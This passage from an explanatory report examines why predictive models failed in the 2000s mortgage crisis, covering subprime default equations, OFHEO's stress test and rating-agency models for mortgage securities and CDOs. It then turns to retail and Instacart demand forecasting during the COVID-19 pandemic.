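This is a relationship change caused by reliance on the score itself. Rajan and colleagues present it as an example of Lucas's critique. The journal version of their paper, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that lenders who sell their loans have an incentive to pick borrowers who rate well on the characteristics investors see, even when other information about those borrowers is unfavorable.

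The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe what loan officers knew. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and 50% by 2006. Interest rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where a loan officer's judgement should be worth most. Some of the unexplained variation in 1997 may have been arbitrary pricing, but the figures suggest that lenders were leaving much less to their staff's discretion.

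Rajan and colleagues fitted their equation to loans from 1997 to 2000, then used it to predict defaults on loans from each of the next six years. The predictions below are the actual default rates minus the average errors reported in their paper.

| Year of loan | Actual defaults within two years | Predicted defaults | Average credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 611 |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 624 |
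| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 637 |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 639 |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 639 |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 636 |

The data ended in May 2008, so the last row slightly understates defaults.

Between 2001 and 2003 the actual default rate fell, but the equation predicted a steeper fall, partly because average scores were rising, and its error grew every year. A lender watching only the actual rate would have been reassured. By the end of 2005, anyone comparing actual with predicted defaults on 2003 loans could have found about 70% more than predicted. Lenders had not yet made the 2006 loans, which did far worse.

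Two further checks support the explanation. Unrecorded information should matter more when the borrower has documented little. Consistent with this, with the equation refitted each year, the error on 2006 loans was 20 percentage points for borrowers with low documentation and 10 for those with full documentation. Rajan and colleagues also predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation grew rapidly, and found errors of only about 1 point.

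They considered whether cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, but interest rates for people with the same score converged. Under that explanation, the rates should have spread out, because lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more. The study's main weakness is that it compares years rather than lenders, because the data did not include how many loans each lender sold. Anything else that changed steadily between 2001 and 2006 could therefore account for part of the result.

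### A stress test with equations from the 1990s

By June 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. A 1992 law had created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which had to set their capital requirements with a stress test. The test calculated how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of bad conditions. When the test came into force in 2002, prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in every quarter until the government took control of them in September 2008. They eventually needed $187.5 billion of public money.

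In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted the test's equations to loans from 1979 to 1997 and never refitted them. The equations included the loan's age, its original loan-to-value ratio and the chance that the borrower owed more than the house was worth, but not the borrower's credit score, which lenders did not use widely until later.

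To isolate errors in the equations, Frame and colleagues ran them with the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. The equations still forecast that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, both at the end of 2007 and in 2008. The actual figures were about 2.0% and 2.5%, respectively. The forecasts had also been too low from 2002 to 2006, but by small amounts that would have been easy to dismiss.

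Refitting the same equations every quarter, on the latest seven years of data, cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The weight on the loan-to-value ratio had changed the most. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, it was 16 times as likely.

The table shows how much earlier OFHEO would have seen a capital shortfall if it had used better equations with its own assumptions about house prices. The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 45 basis points against the loans they guaranteed, so an estimated loss above that level would have revealed a shortfall.

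| Equations | Estimated losses first exceed 45 basis points | Estimate when the government took control |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted in the 1990s | Third quarter of 2008 | 51 basis points |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 170 basis points |
| Refitted, with more variables | Late 2007 | About 370 basis points |

The extra variables were credit scores, documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. Most of the improvement came from the last two.

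OFHEO had based the price path in its test on house prices in Texas and neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. On that path, prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before falling by as much as 11%. After 2006, national prices fell by 18%, with no initial rise. The delay mattered because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, when the path had prices rising.

Using the actual path of house prices in the old equations would have moved the warning up to the end of 2007, no earlier than refitting did. With both changes and the extra variables, estimated losses reached 67 basis points in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover, but nobody had the actual price path then. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for missing the depth of the fall, since a test harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth, but they do criticise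 the test for assuming ten quarters of rising prices.

The test also ignored loans that the companies had not yet acquired. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 would have missed those losses whatever equation it used. Government auditors had advised against including future business because any assumption about it would be speculative.

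Frame and colleagues suggest several reasons why OFHEO did not change its equations. The law required that anyone with the data be able to reproduce the test. "The model can't be a black box," the agency's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999. OFHEO therefore published every equation and parameter, so each change required a cumbersome public rule-making. Publication also allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to work out which risks the test would miss. And OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, while the two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

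### A 5% chance of falling prices

Gerardi and colleagues asked whether anyone could have predicted the foreclosures (repossessions by lenders) with the data available in 2005. They split the growth in foreclosures $f$ over time $t$ into two parts, where $p$ is the level of house prices:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dp} \times \frac{dp}{dt}$$

Forecasters can use an equation to estimate how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices ($df/dp$), but they must assume how those prices change over time ($dp/dt$).

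Gerardi and colleagues fitted default equations of the kind the industry used to data up to 2004, then entered the house prices that followed. The equations predicted a large rise in foreclosures from 2007, even though prices had not fallen in the years when lenders made almost all the subprime loans in the data. Equations fitted to loan records predicted a smaller rise than those fitted to records of Massachusetts homeowners going back to the late 1980s, which included a period of falling prices. As far as the researchers could tell, the industry made little use of the Massachusetts records.

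Analysts at the time also had good estimates of how house prices affected mortgage losses. In August 2005 a large investment bank calculated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17% of its value if house prices fell by 5% over the life of the pool. By the time of the study, market prices implied a loss of 18.3% on such a pool. But the bank gave this "meltdown" a probability of only 5%, compared with 50% for a 5% rise in house prices and 15% for an 11% rise.

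At a probability of 5%, the meltdown scenario adds 0.05 × 17, or 0.85 percentage points, to the pool's average expected loss. At 50%, it would have added 8.5 points. One bad outcome is not enough to prove that 5% was wrong, and in 2005 economists still disagreed about whether houses were overpriced. But the average is a poor guide to this kind of risk because a fall in house prices affects every pool at once. An investor who owns a hundred pools has a 5% chance of heavy losses on all of them, and buying more pools does not reduce that chance.

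### Where the studies disagree

Gerardi and colleagues consider the fall in house prices the main cause of the foreclosures. Loans also became riskier, mainly because borrowers put less money down, but not by enough to explain the foreclosures. The average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans from 2004. Gerardi and Willen reached a similar conclusion in a study of Massachusetts with Adam Shapiro, quoted in The New Republic's *Did Weak Lending Standards Really Drive the Crisis?* They concluded that there would have been no major foreclosure crisis if prices had not fallen, regardless of lending standards. Given the fall in prices, foreclosures would have risen substantially even under the standards of 2002, though they would have risen much less without subprime lending.

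Rajan and colleagues reply that their equation already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, before falling house prices could have affected them. They also tested how much of the later error could be explained by house prices. For 2006 loans, the original equation was wrong by 25.5 percentage points. Refitting it on all loans up to 2005 reduced the error to 15.1. Adding the actual change in house prices in each state over the following two years reduced it to 6.1. For 2005 loans, the same steps reduced the error from 14.7 to 8.3 and then 4.9.

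These steps roughly separate the error due to the equation's age, the error due to unforeseen changes in house prices, and the error that remains after correcting for both. On that reading, age and prices each contributed more to the error on 2006 loans than the remainder did. The separation is imperfect because refitting also captures some of the change in lenders' behaviour. It also overstates how much refitting could have helped at the time, since the two-year outcomes of 2005 loans were not known until 2007. For loans from 2001 to 2004, including house prices made little difference. The evidence is therefore consistent with an equation that was already failing before prices fell and failed much more badly afterwards.

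The studies also examined different loans. By 2006, 44% of the subprime loans in Rajan and colleagues' sample had low documentation. Among Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the share was around 10% in early 2005 and grew only modestly. That may be why Frame and colleagues found that documentation and credit scores added little to their forecasts.

Kiefer and Mayock challenge the securitisation explanation more directly. Using millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, they fitted an equation to each year's loans and tested it on every other year's. The 2006 equation predicted 37% too few defaults on house purchase loans from 2007, and still 12% too few when they supplied the actual path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment. The 2009 equation, also supplied with the actual path of these variables, predicted 42% too many defaults on 2015 loans. Private securitisation had almost disappeared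 by then, so it cannot have caused this later error. They suggest instead that the link between what borrowers expect when they take out a loan and what then happens to them keeps changing.

But equations can fail for different reasons in different periods. If lenders screen borrowers poorly, equations should predict too few defaults, especially on loans with low credit scores and little documentation. Rajan and colleagues found that pattern before 2007. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that their own equations also often predicted too few defaults. They could not tell whether lending standards had slipped in ways the data did not record or whether they had misjudged how sharply foreclosures rise when prices fall. They also take no position on why house prices rose and fell. If easy lending helped to push prices up, then it caused part of the effect that the studies attribute to prices.

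Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method of the kind later AI lenders adopted, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions were usually worse than those of the logistic equation. Fitting the models to loans from both good and bad years generally made the logistic equation more stable but did little for the random forest.

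## Credit ratings of mortgage securities, 2004–2008

Most investors in subprime mortgages bought securities backed by pools of loans and relied on credit ratings to judge the risk, rather than modelling defaults themselves. Between 2000 and 2007, the rating agency Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of these securities and gave 90% of them, by value, its top rating, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010). Moody's also rated $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were built from pieces of other securities, and gave 84% of them the top rating. By the end of 2008, it had downgraded more than 90% of the top-rated CDO securities from 2006.

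Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the rating business. The top rating is Aaa at Moody's and AAA at the other two. Since the 1970s the issuer of a security has chosen the agency and paid for the rating. Investors relied on ratings partly because few could get data on individual loans and because of regulation. American banks, for instance, had to hold five times as much capital against a security rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, as against one rated AAA.

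### Slices that take losses in a fixed order

When lenders securitise mortgages, a separate company holds the pooled loans and sells investors bonds in slices, called tranches. The senior slice has first claim on the borrowers' payments, and the bottom slice takes the first losses. In the inquiry staff's typical example, AAA bonds make up 80% of the total, A and AA bonds 15%, BBB bonds 3%, and the bottom slice the remaining 2%.

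If such a pool loses 2% of its value, the bottom slice is worthless and everyone else gets paid. If it loses 5%, the BBB slice is worthless too. A rise in the pool's losses from 2% to 5% therefore takes BBB investors from losing nothing to losing everything, while AAA investors are safe until losses reach 20%.

BBB slices were hard to sell, but CDOs bought them. A typical CDO of this kind bought BBB slices from many mortgage pools and issued its own slices against them, with 76% rated AAA. Whether those AAA ratings were reasonable depended on how likely the BBB slices were to fail together.

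### The same loans with and without a shared bad year

In a simplified example, a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a default costs the whole loan. The senior slice is 80% of the pool, so it loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the loans default independently, the chance of that is about 0.1%.

Now suppose a loan's chance of default is 5% in nine years out of ten and 55% in the tenth, when house prices fall. The average is still 10%, but in the bad year more than 20 loans will almost certainly default, so the senior slice loses money in about one year in ten.

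| | Loans fail independently | Loans share a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of default | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of more than 20 defaults | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average loss on the senior slice | 0.0016% | 4.4% |
| Rating on Moody's scale | borderline Aaa | Ba2 |

The last row uses Moody's benchmarks for expected (average) loss. The limit for a Aaa bond was 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. Ba2 is eleven steps below Aaa and is not investment grade.

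Correlation measures the difference between the two columns. If $p$ is the chance that one loan defaults, the correlation between two loans' defaults is

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both default}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation between the two loans' defaults is zero in the first column. In the second, both loans default with probability 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325, which gives a correlation of 0.25.

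Past data may not show that defaults are correlated. If bad years come at random, ten years of records have a 35% chance of containing none. An analyst whose records contained no bad years would see a 5% default rate and no correlation, and would put the chance of more than 20 defaults at about one in 50 million.

A CDO's senior slice can lose even more than a mortgage pool's when many pools do badly together. Suppose a CDO owns one BBB slice from each of 100 such pools, and each slice becomes worthless if its pool has a bad year. If the pools' bad years are independent, about ten slices fail and the CDO's senior slice is nearly safe. If house prices fall across the country, all 100 slices fail at once. The senior slice of each mortgage pool then loses 44% of its value, and the CDO's senior slice loses all of its value.

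### How Moody's rated a pool of mortgages

From about 1996 until the end of 2006, Moody's rated subprime mortgage securities in four steps, according to the inquiry staff. An analyst first estimated the average loss on the pool from the characteristics of its loans. For one hypothetical pool, raising the average loan-to-value ratio by ten points increased the expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%. The analyst then adjusted the estimate according to Moody's opinion of the lender.

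The second step was to choose a standard deviation, a measure of how far losses might stray from the average. It was smaller for pools with more loans and for pools spread over more of the country. The average and standard deviation, together with an assumed lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large losses, gave a probability for every possible loss. The less correlated an analyst expected defaults in different regions to be, the lower the calculated probability of large losses.

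Third, the analyst calculated each slice's expected loss. A slice with a cushion $C$ below it loses nothing until the pool's loss $L$ exceeds $C$, so

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{L > C} (L - C)\,P(L)$$

Rating agencies compared the result with the benchmarks to assign a rating. The AAA slice could include all of the pool except the cushion it needed, so a 20% cushion allowed an AAA slice of up to 80%.

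Last, a committee of analysts and managers discussed the deal and voted. The published rating was theirs, and they could depart from the calculation.

### How the agencies rated a CDO

CDO analysts converted the rating of each security in the pool into a default probability, without analyzing the underlying mortgages. They used tables based on the long-term performance of bonds with the same rating. If a mortgage security's BBB rating was too generous, the error carried over into the CDO's rating.

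Gary Witt, a statistician who helped run Moody's CDO group until September 2005, explained the next step to the inquiry in *Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt 2010). Moody's replaced the actual pool with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently, and called this number the diversity score. In his example, a pool of 100 BBB bonds, each worth $1 million with a 5% chance of default, supports a senior slice of $70 million. If the analyst treats the pool as ten independent bonds of $10 million each, the senior slice loses money when four or more default.

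The table extends the example to other diversity scores, again assuming that nothing is recovered after a default. The last column uses a limit from Fitch, which allowed at most a 0.08% chance that losses would reach a AAA slice within seven years.

| Diversity score | Chance that losses exceed 30% | Largest AAA slice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.003% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 57% |

The diversity score of a large pool could not exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between its securities. Moody's assumed a correlation of 14% between two securities backed by subprime mortgages, so a pool of these counted as at most seven independent bonds, however many it held. But Moody's assumed a correlation of only 3% between a security backed by prime mortgages and one backed by subprime mortgages. A large pool split equally between the two kinds had an average correlation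 of 8.5% and counted as nearly twelve independent bonds, although falling house prices would hurt both kinds.

In June 2005 Moody's switched to the normal copula, which S&P and Fitch already used. In its simplest form, a computer draws a random number for each bond:

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

$M$ is the same for every bond and stands for something like the state of the economy, while $\varepsilon_i$ affects only bond $i$. Bond $i$ defaults if $Z_i$ falls below a threshold that matches its default probability. After thousands of draws, the analyst finds the loss that the pool exceeds only with the tiny probability permitted for AAA. If that loss is 30%, the model allows 70% of the pool to be rated AAA.

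Witt had reservations about this method because the normal distribution is known for underestimating the probability of extreme outcomes. In August 2004 he had published an alternative that would have required larger cushions for Aaa slices than the diversity score did, but Moody's did not adopt it for mortgage CDOs. He considers the copula an improvement for CDOs built from BBB slices, but thinks it may have lowered standards for those built from higher-rated securities.

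### Old data and educated guesses

Moody's built a newer mortgage model in 2003 from more than 500,000 loans. The model ran each loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average. But Moody's used it for prime loans and for Alt-A loans, which fall between prime and subprime. Moody's phased in a subprime version only in late 2006, after lenders had made most of the loans that performed worst.

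Moody's had even less evidence for its CDO correlations. It acknowledged in September 2000 that securities of this kind had rarely defaulted, so it based its assumptions on prior views about how closely different assets were related. Witt understood these assumptions to be "educated guesses" drawn from discussions with colleagues. Moody's used them with slight changes until June 2005, while the pools changed a great deal. A typical CDO in 1999–2002 was one third residential mortgages, with the rest in commercial property, credit cards, aircraft leases and other assets. After losses on several of those other assets, CDO managers concentrated on property, and the average diversity score fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004. Moody's could see this input drift in the contents of each pool.

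The 2005 correlations drew on more data, but still from years without a national fall in house prices. Witt thinks, with hindsight, that the correlations should have been higher. But he argues that much higher numbers would have been difficult to justify at the time, because past losses did not support them and investors were accepting ever lower returns on Aaa CDO slices. The extra interest that investors demanded fell from more than 60 basis points in 2003 to less than 30 by June 2005.

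Few people had time to look into it. The number of deals grew by 50% a year, and the CDO group had no independent research staff. Investment banks hired away its analysts, and Witt lost one candidate he particularly wanted because his boss would not pay an extra $20,000. "I did not feel that we were getting the ratings wrong", he writes, but he thought Moody's was spending far too little on making sure they were accurate.

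Some S&P employees thought their numbers were wrong. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), lists dozens of internal messages. In March 2005 an employee complained that S&P could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". The employee added that S&P had known for some time that its requirements for the lower subprime slices, rated B and BB, were too lenient. In May 2006 another employee reported an apparent error in the new CDO correlations and mentioned a decision to change them "in the future". In a December 2006 message, an employee hoped that colleagues would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

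Investigators picked these messages from a very large number, and the most specific warning concerned the lower-rated slices, not the AAA ones. Even so, the messages show that staff had identified particular faults in the models while the agency was still using them.

*Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' summary of its final report, found that Moody's and S&P often did not apply their revised models to existing securities. The agencies also helped banks get deals to market before tougher criteria took effect. Witt writes that one reason for reluctance to update was that Moody's published its CDO method, so any change to it had immediate and obvious consequences for outstanding ratings.

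Every month, Moody's checked the securities it had already rated. It took the share of borrowers in each pool who were behind on payments, applied assumed rates at which late payments turn into losses, and flagged slices whose cushion against losses looked too small. This was a sensible way to estimate losses before they occurred. But it detected trouble only after borrowers had fallen behind, whereas a better model could have changed a pool's rating while every borrower was still up to date.

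### From the first warnings to the mass downgrades

In October 2006 Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the rating agency, forecast that house prices would crash in nearly 20 metropolitan areas. He also thought prices would probably fall nationally in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression. On 18 January 2007 the rating agency reported that loans from late 2005 and early 2006 were reaching foreclosure much faster than earlier loans had.

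Investors reacted within weeks. The ABX indices tracked the price of insurance against default on subprime securities, and by 27 February the index for the newest BBB slices had fallen from 100 to 67.

Moody's kept its ratings. In March it tested what would happen to a CDO made entirely of subprime securities if 10% of them defaulted and Moody's downgraded the rest by four steps. Every slice would be downgraded, and all those below Aaa would lose investment grade. Moody's stressed that the scenario was hypothetical. On 20 April it projected losses of 6% to 8% on most pools of 2006 subprime loans and did not expect to downgrade a material number of bonds rated A or higher.

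On 10 July 2007, S&P placed 612 subprime slices on watch for a downgrade, and that afternoon Moody's downgraded 399 slices worth $5.3 billion. The next day Moody's put 184 CDO slices on watch, and on 12 July S&P downgraded 498 of its 612. National house prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak. At Moody's, the first downgrades covered only 1.3% of the main 2006 subprime securities, and almost all were of slices rated Baa (Moody's equivalent of BBB) or lower.

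The agencies kept rating new deals. After 10 July, Moody's rated another $119 billion of mortgage securities, 90% of them Aaa, and $51 billion of CDOs, 88% of them Aaa. In September Eric Kolchinsky, who ran Moody's mortgage CDO group, told Witt that more mass downgrades of mortgage securities were imminent. He feared his supervisor would make him keep rating CDOs based on the securities' old ratings and then downgrade the CDOs immediately. Witt, by then in another department, emailed the head of credit policy, who immediately changed the rules so that new CDO ratings took the coming downgrades into account. A few weeks later Moody's moved Kolchinsky out of the rating agency.

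The downgrades sped up in the autumn. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports more than 2,000 in November 2007 alone, when 500 slices fell by more than ten steps. Moody's average downgrade of these complex securities was 4.7 steps in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, compared with an average change of 1.8 steps for company bonds in the 2000–2002 recession. By 2010 Moody's had downgraded $2.5 trillion of mortgage securities and $564 billion of CDOs.

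The inquiry staff counted the slices of securities issued in 2006 that Moody's had downgraded and the slices that had failed to repay promised principal.

| Securities from 2006 | Downgraded | Failed to repay principal |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities, Aaa | about 80% | just under 10% |
| Mortgage securities, Baa | over 90% | over 80% |
| CDOs, Aaa | over 90% | about 80% |
| CDOs, Baa | over 90% | over 90% |

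Although their ratings had collapsed, most Aaa mortgage slices were still paying in full at the time of the count, while most Aaa CDO slices were not. In the worked example, a shared bad year likewise damages the senior slice of a mortgage pool but wipes out the senior slice of a CDO.

### AAA slices larger than the model allowed

The agencies also departed from their own models. For *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) obtained data from an unnamed agency, one of the three big ones, on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The data included the agency's inputs and its model's results, so they could compare the size of the AAA slice the model allowed with the size the agency approved.

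Researchers first checked that the rating agency's model was ordinary by running their own simple copula simulation with average characteristics of each pool. The resulting AAA slices had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's. The agency's model allowed 63.4% of the average CDO to be AAA, but the agency approved 75.5%. The difference, an overlay averaging 12.1 percentage points, was positive for 84% of the CDOs.

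The agency's overlay, its addition to the AAA share allowed by the model, was largest for the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the lowest fifth, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, AAA slices were about the same size whatever the pool contained. The average overlay also grew every year after 2004 and reached 18.2 points in 2007.

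An agency might have good reasons to override its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang tested the reasons that agencies usually give and found that together they explained very little of the overlays. The overlays also did not make the ratings more accurate. With other features of the deals held constant, a CDO whose overlay was 10 points larger had about 21% higher odds of a more severe downgrade. The agencies may have had some other reason that is not in the data, but it would have to be one that made CDOs look safer even though they later performed worse.

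The agency also applied a looser standard for AAA than the one it published. The published standard limited the probability that losses would reach a AAA slice, but before April 2007 only about 1% of the CDOs met that limit. Around 92% met only the looser limit for AA. From April 2007 nearly all new CDOs met the AAA limit, but the agency kept monitoring older ones against the AA limit. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of any change. Using the looser limit added only 2.7 points to the average AAA slice by itself. When they removed both the overlay and the looser limit, the AAA slices deserved an average rating of BBB, which they estimated would have reduced the value of the 916 CDOs by $86 billion. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), reaches the same average rating.

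More than one agency appears to have followed this practice. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found documents showing that agencies often made "out of model" adjustments.

Some ratings also involved plain mistakes. Griffin and Tang found 27 CDOs with quite different pools but identical loss estimates at all 19 rating levels, which would be almost impossible if anyone had run the model on each of them. They also cite press reports of coding errors in the ratings of constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), a type of CDO that used heavy borrowing. The Financial Times uncovered one error at Moody's in 2008, and S&P admitted to errors affecting five deals.

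### One rating or two

An issuer that pays for its own ratings can ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the most generous. If issuers do this, securities with a single rating should do worse. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied CDOs backed by mortgage and other asset-backed securities and found that slices rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. They call this suggestive evidence of ratings shopping.

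Later evidence is less favourable to this explanation. Griffin and Tang followed CDOs of all types until July 2009 and found that the number of ratings made no difference once they allowed for the year of issue. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The two agencies often disagreed about correlations and even about the quality of the same pool, yet they typically approved AAA slices of identical size. Each adjusted its results upwards when the other's assumptions were more lenient, so on this account issuers did not need to hide a strict rating.

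Witt saw the pressure come through market share. Interest rates rose in 2004, but S&P did not update the rates it assumed, so it rated the lower slices of mortgage securities higher than Moody's did, and issuers went to S&P. Moody's also lost CDO business because it gave lower ratings to CDOs that held securities it had not rated. It regained business when S&P updated its assumptions in mid-2005.

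### The defence that nobody foresaw it

In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive told the Senate that neither Moody's nor most other participants had fully anticipated how far and how fast the housing market would deteriorate. S&P's president gave a similar defence. Witt agrees with much of this defence. He writes that models based on fairly recent data implicitly ruled out a national fall in house prices, and that almost everyone else in the market made the same assumption. The low returns that investors accepted on Aaa CDO slices support his view, at least for the period until early 2007.

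This is a largely fair account of 2004 and 2005, although analysts at one investment bank had already calculated how badly a fall in house prices would hurt subprime pools. It is less fair for late 2006 and 2007, when Zandi was forecasting a national fall and investors were marking down BBB slices. McDaniel also pointed out that Moody's had been commenting on looser lending standards since 2003. But the agency's basic method for subprime loans dated from 1996.

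The defence that nobody could have predicted house prices does not apply to the overlays, because Griffin and Tang judged the agency by its own assumptions about correlation and default. An agency that was completely wrong about housing could still have limited AAA slices to the size its model allowed.

But the overlays cannot explain the collapse of mortgage CDOs either. They were smaller for CDOs built from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, averaging 8.1 points, than for CDOs built from company loans, where they averaged 16.0 points. Yet by July 2009 the agency had downgraded 78.6% of the AAA slices in the first group and 30.0% in the second. When almost every BBB mortgage slice fails, making the AAA slice eight points smaller barely reduces its losses. The main fault lay in the inputs, which were the ratings of the mortgage slices and the correlation between them.

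The agencies may have been slow to correct those inputs because of the fees they earned. They charged up to $135,000 to rate a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a CDO, according to the Senate subcommittee's summary. The three agencies' revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, mostly because of complex products (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). This growth doesn't prove that fees affected the ratings, though, and SEC staff who examined more than two million emails found only a few embarrassing ones.

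In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. One rated new CDOs and the other monitored them afterwards. The rating department used more favourable assumptions for the same CDOs, and those with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. Changes to the pools between the two assessments did not explain the difference. Both departments had the same historical data and neither knew the future, so limited data and foresight do not explain why the rating department was more optimistic.

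Witt's account suggests that managers seldom had to ask for a wrong rating. His instructions were to get the ratings right first and maximise profits second, and he could lose business if he had a reason based on past data. A fear about the future was hard to defend against a colleague's market-share figures. When the commercial property group at Moody's tightened its standards at the start of the crisis, it could point to markets that were already in trouble. Witt recalls that the group's market share still fell from 75% to 25%.

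## Demand forecasts in the pandemic, 2020–2022

In March 2020 governments closed shops, offices and schools, and forecasts ranging from toilet paper sales to electricity use went wrong within days. Unlike the mortgage lenders of 2006, the organisations using these forecasts knew when and why conditions had changed, but they still had to find out how wrong their forecasts had become. That took power companies a day and banks much longer. Shops could count their sales every evening, but sales were a misleading measure of demand whenever the shelves were empty. All of these organisations also had to judge how long the change would last, which they could not work out from data, however quickly it arrived.

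### Why sales records understated demand

Large retailers forecast at every level, from a whole market down to a single product, and they use the product forecasts mostly for operational decisions, as Fildes, Ma and Kolassa explain in *Retail forecasting* (2019). A typical product forecast starts from past sales, then allows for the season and for any planned promotion. But a shop cannot sell what it does not have, so its records show

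$$\text{sales} = \min(\text{demand},\ \text{stock})$$

Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week and customers suddenly want 200. Each week the shop orders its forecast plus 10% for safety, and it updates the forecast by exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2. In the first week it receives 110 packs, sells them all and raises its forecast to 102. In the second week it receives 112, sells them all and raises its forecast to 104. The forecast grows by 2% a week, so the shop needs 31 updates before its orders meet demand. Throughout that time, recorded sales are only 10% above forecast, so the error looks modest.

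Missed deliveries make the forecast even worse. If no stock arrives for two weeks, the shop records zero sales in both and the forecast falls from 100 to 64, while customers are still asking for 200.

Panic buying distorts the record in the other direction. A family that buys three months' supply of toilet paper in one trip uses no more than before, and will buy none for a while. Like Cisco's duplicate orders, its purchases are a poor measure of how much the family needs.

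*Post-script*, a later update by Fildes, Kolassa and Ma to their review, lists the periods that retailers had to mark as uninformative before using their sales data again. These include store closures, panic buying and the stock-outs that followed. Retailers also had to sort through the valid sales. Promotions on staples such as olive oil had enormous effects early in the pandemic, probably because people were hoarding, and a planner who expected the same effects from the next promotion would have ordered far too much. Demand also jumped for jigsaw puzzles and cat litter boxes, which few planners would have thought to check.

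Dan Mitchell, retail director at the analytics company SAS, told Supply Chain Dive that retailers' inventory, sales and receipts data were not a good way to monitor actual conditions. SAS added Google searches, case numbers and lockdown dates to its models.

### What retailers and their suppliers measured

Few independent measurements exist of how the pandemic affected demand forecasts. In September 2021, Fildes and colleagues could find no published research on its effect on forecasting at individual retailers, and guessed that the forecasters had been too busy to work with academics. The available figures mostly come from software vendors and from companies describing how they fixed their own forecasts.

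The supply-chain software company E2open studied makers of essential goods in North America from January to August 2020. According to its *Blueprint for Managing Supply Chain Disruptions of Any Size* (2021), weekly forecast errors jumped to almost 45% above their earlier level when panic buying began in March. They settled at nearly 30% above that level by about mid-April and stayed there through the summer. A forecast that normally missed by 20% would have missed by about 29% at the peak and about 26% afterwards. The proportion of orders that manufacturers could ship also fell from its pre-pandemic level, by 13% in the spring and 10% in the summer.

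E2open adds that its own AI reduced errors by 30% in the spring and 37% in the summer. These figures come from a sales document that does not name the manufacturers or describe the forecasts used for comparison. The document also mentions reports that other vendors had told clients to turn their AI off.

Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, got feedback much faster than a manufacturer. Its software predicts whether an item will be on the shelf when a worker arrives to collect it, and the worker marks the item as found or not found. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a measure of the predictions' accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. The drop alerted Instacart's engineers, who cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three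 hours. By June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%.

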